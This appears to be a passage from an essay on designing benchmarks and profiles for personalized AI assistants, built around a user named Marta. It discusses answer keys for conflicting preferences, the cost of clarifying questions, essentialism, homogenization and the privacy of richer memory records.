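In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which version of the user a system ought to serve. They name four candidates: what attracts the user now, what the user explicitly asks for, what the system infers is good for them, and what fits their earlier commitments. For Marta these could be an evening off, a running routine, a gentler form of exercise, and the training plan she abandoned. The designers of a benchmark with one correct reply have to choose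 among them before they can score anything. The paper is a position paper with no experiment, so it does not show how often the four differ. They clearly can, though, and anyone who writes an answer key for such a case is judging how to treat people as well as stating what the user prefers.

A more practical argument is that scoring needs a definite answer, which makes results easy to compute and reproduce. Some researchers remove conflicts to get one. According to *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' long-term memory, surrounds its evidence with sessions chosen to avoid conflicting information that would invalidate the question.

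But a scoring rule can be definite about what the assistant should do without containing a single preference value. Marta's two requests about Saturday could form a multiple-choice pair with the same four options:

| Reply | "Where should I book for Saturday?" | "Where should I book for Saturday with my friends?" |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet restaurant | Wrong | Wrong |
| A lively restaurant | Wrong | Right |
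| One of each, depending on the company | Right | Wrong |
| "Who is coming?" | Right | Wrong |

A program could score this without a model judge. If passing required correct answers to both requests, an assistant that always followed one stored value would fail, and so would one that always asked or hedged. The designers would still have to decide that a guess is wrong in the first column. Some users would accept a guess when a booking is easy to cancel, so the pair works best for choices that are hard to undo.

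The last argument is that answering questions takes effort from the user. Kirk and colleagues list this effort as a risk of personalization and describe it as volunteer labor that benefits the technology's provider. They are especially concerned about minority communities, who may have to do more of it to make a system work for them. An answer key that rewarded questions without limit would add to this burden.

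A fuller record can reduce the number of questions, though. Six of Marta's ten conversations about restaurants concerned her friends. If Saturday is like the past, the assistant's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, and by the rule given earlier it should ask only if a question is less than 40% as bad as a wrong booking. It has no reason to ask about her diet, because the record shows a clear change and nothing since to contradict it. With the newest-value policy, both entries look equally settled, so the assistant can't tell which one to check and must ask about everything or nothing. A conditional answer avoids the question but gives Marta one more sentence to read.

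### The costs of a fixed profile and of a full one

A single-value profile can also lead to what Kirk and colleagues call essentialism, in which a system relies on simplifying assumptions about a person's preferences, values or goals and categorizes them without their consent. They cite a system that infers speakers' values from their remarks and treats "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker values benevolence. The entry "doesn't run" assumes less about the user, but it also treats a few weeks of behavior as a trait.

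Kirk and colleagues separate this from homogenization, in which the system influences what people do. One form makes users behave more like their past selves. If Marta's profile says that she doesn't run, the assistant will suggest fewer runs, she will have fewer occasions to accept one, and her later conversations will seem to confirm the entry. The most-frequent policy is especially prone to this, because each suggestion she accepts adds to the count that produced it. Kirk and colleagues based their 2023 list on research on recommender systems, social media and earlier language models, before personalized assistants were in wide use. The list identifies plausible harms but does not measure them. MemBubble has since found that memory systems narrow a model's suggestions.

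Liu and colleagues recommend that a profile include not only a description of the person but also temporary goals, short-term exclusions, preferences that depend on context, and limits on what the assistant may do without permission. They consider simple tags too coarse for conditions and exceptions, so they propose storing each entry with its scope, date, source and degree of confidence. Their proposal is close to the third policy, but it also lets users inspect and correct the entries.

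A richer profile can also be more invasive. A dated record of Marta's three abandoned attempts at running reveals more about her than "doesn't run", and combined with her diet and her dinners with her father, it might suggest things about her health or family that she never mentioned. She may want an assistant that remembers less, even if its advice is worse. Deleting an old value because she asked is different from deleting it because a newer one arrived. A benchmark could distinguish the two by including users who ask the assistant to forget something, as some do in PersonaMem-v2. The policy that keeps everything would give the wrong answer for those users.
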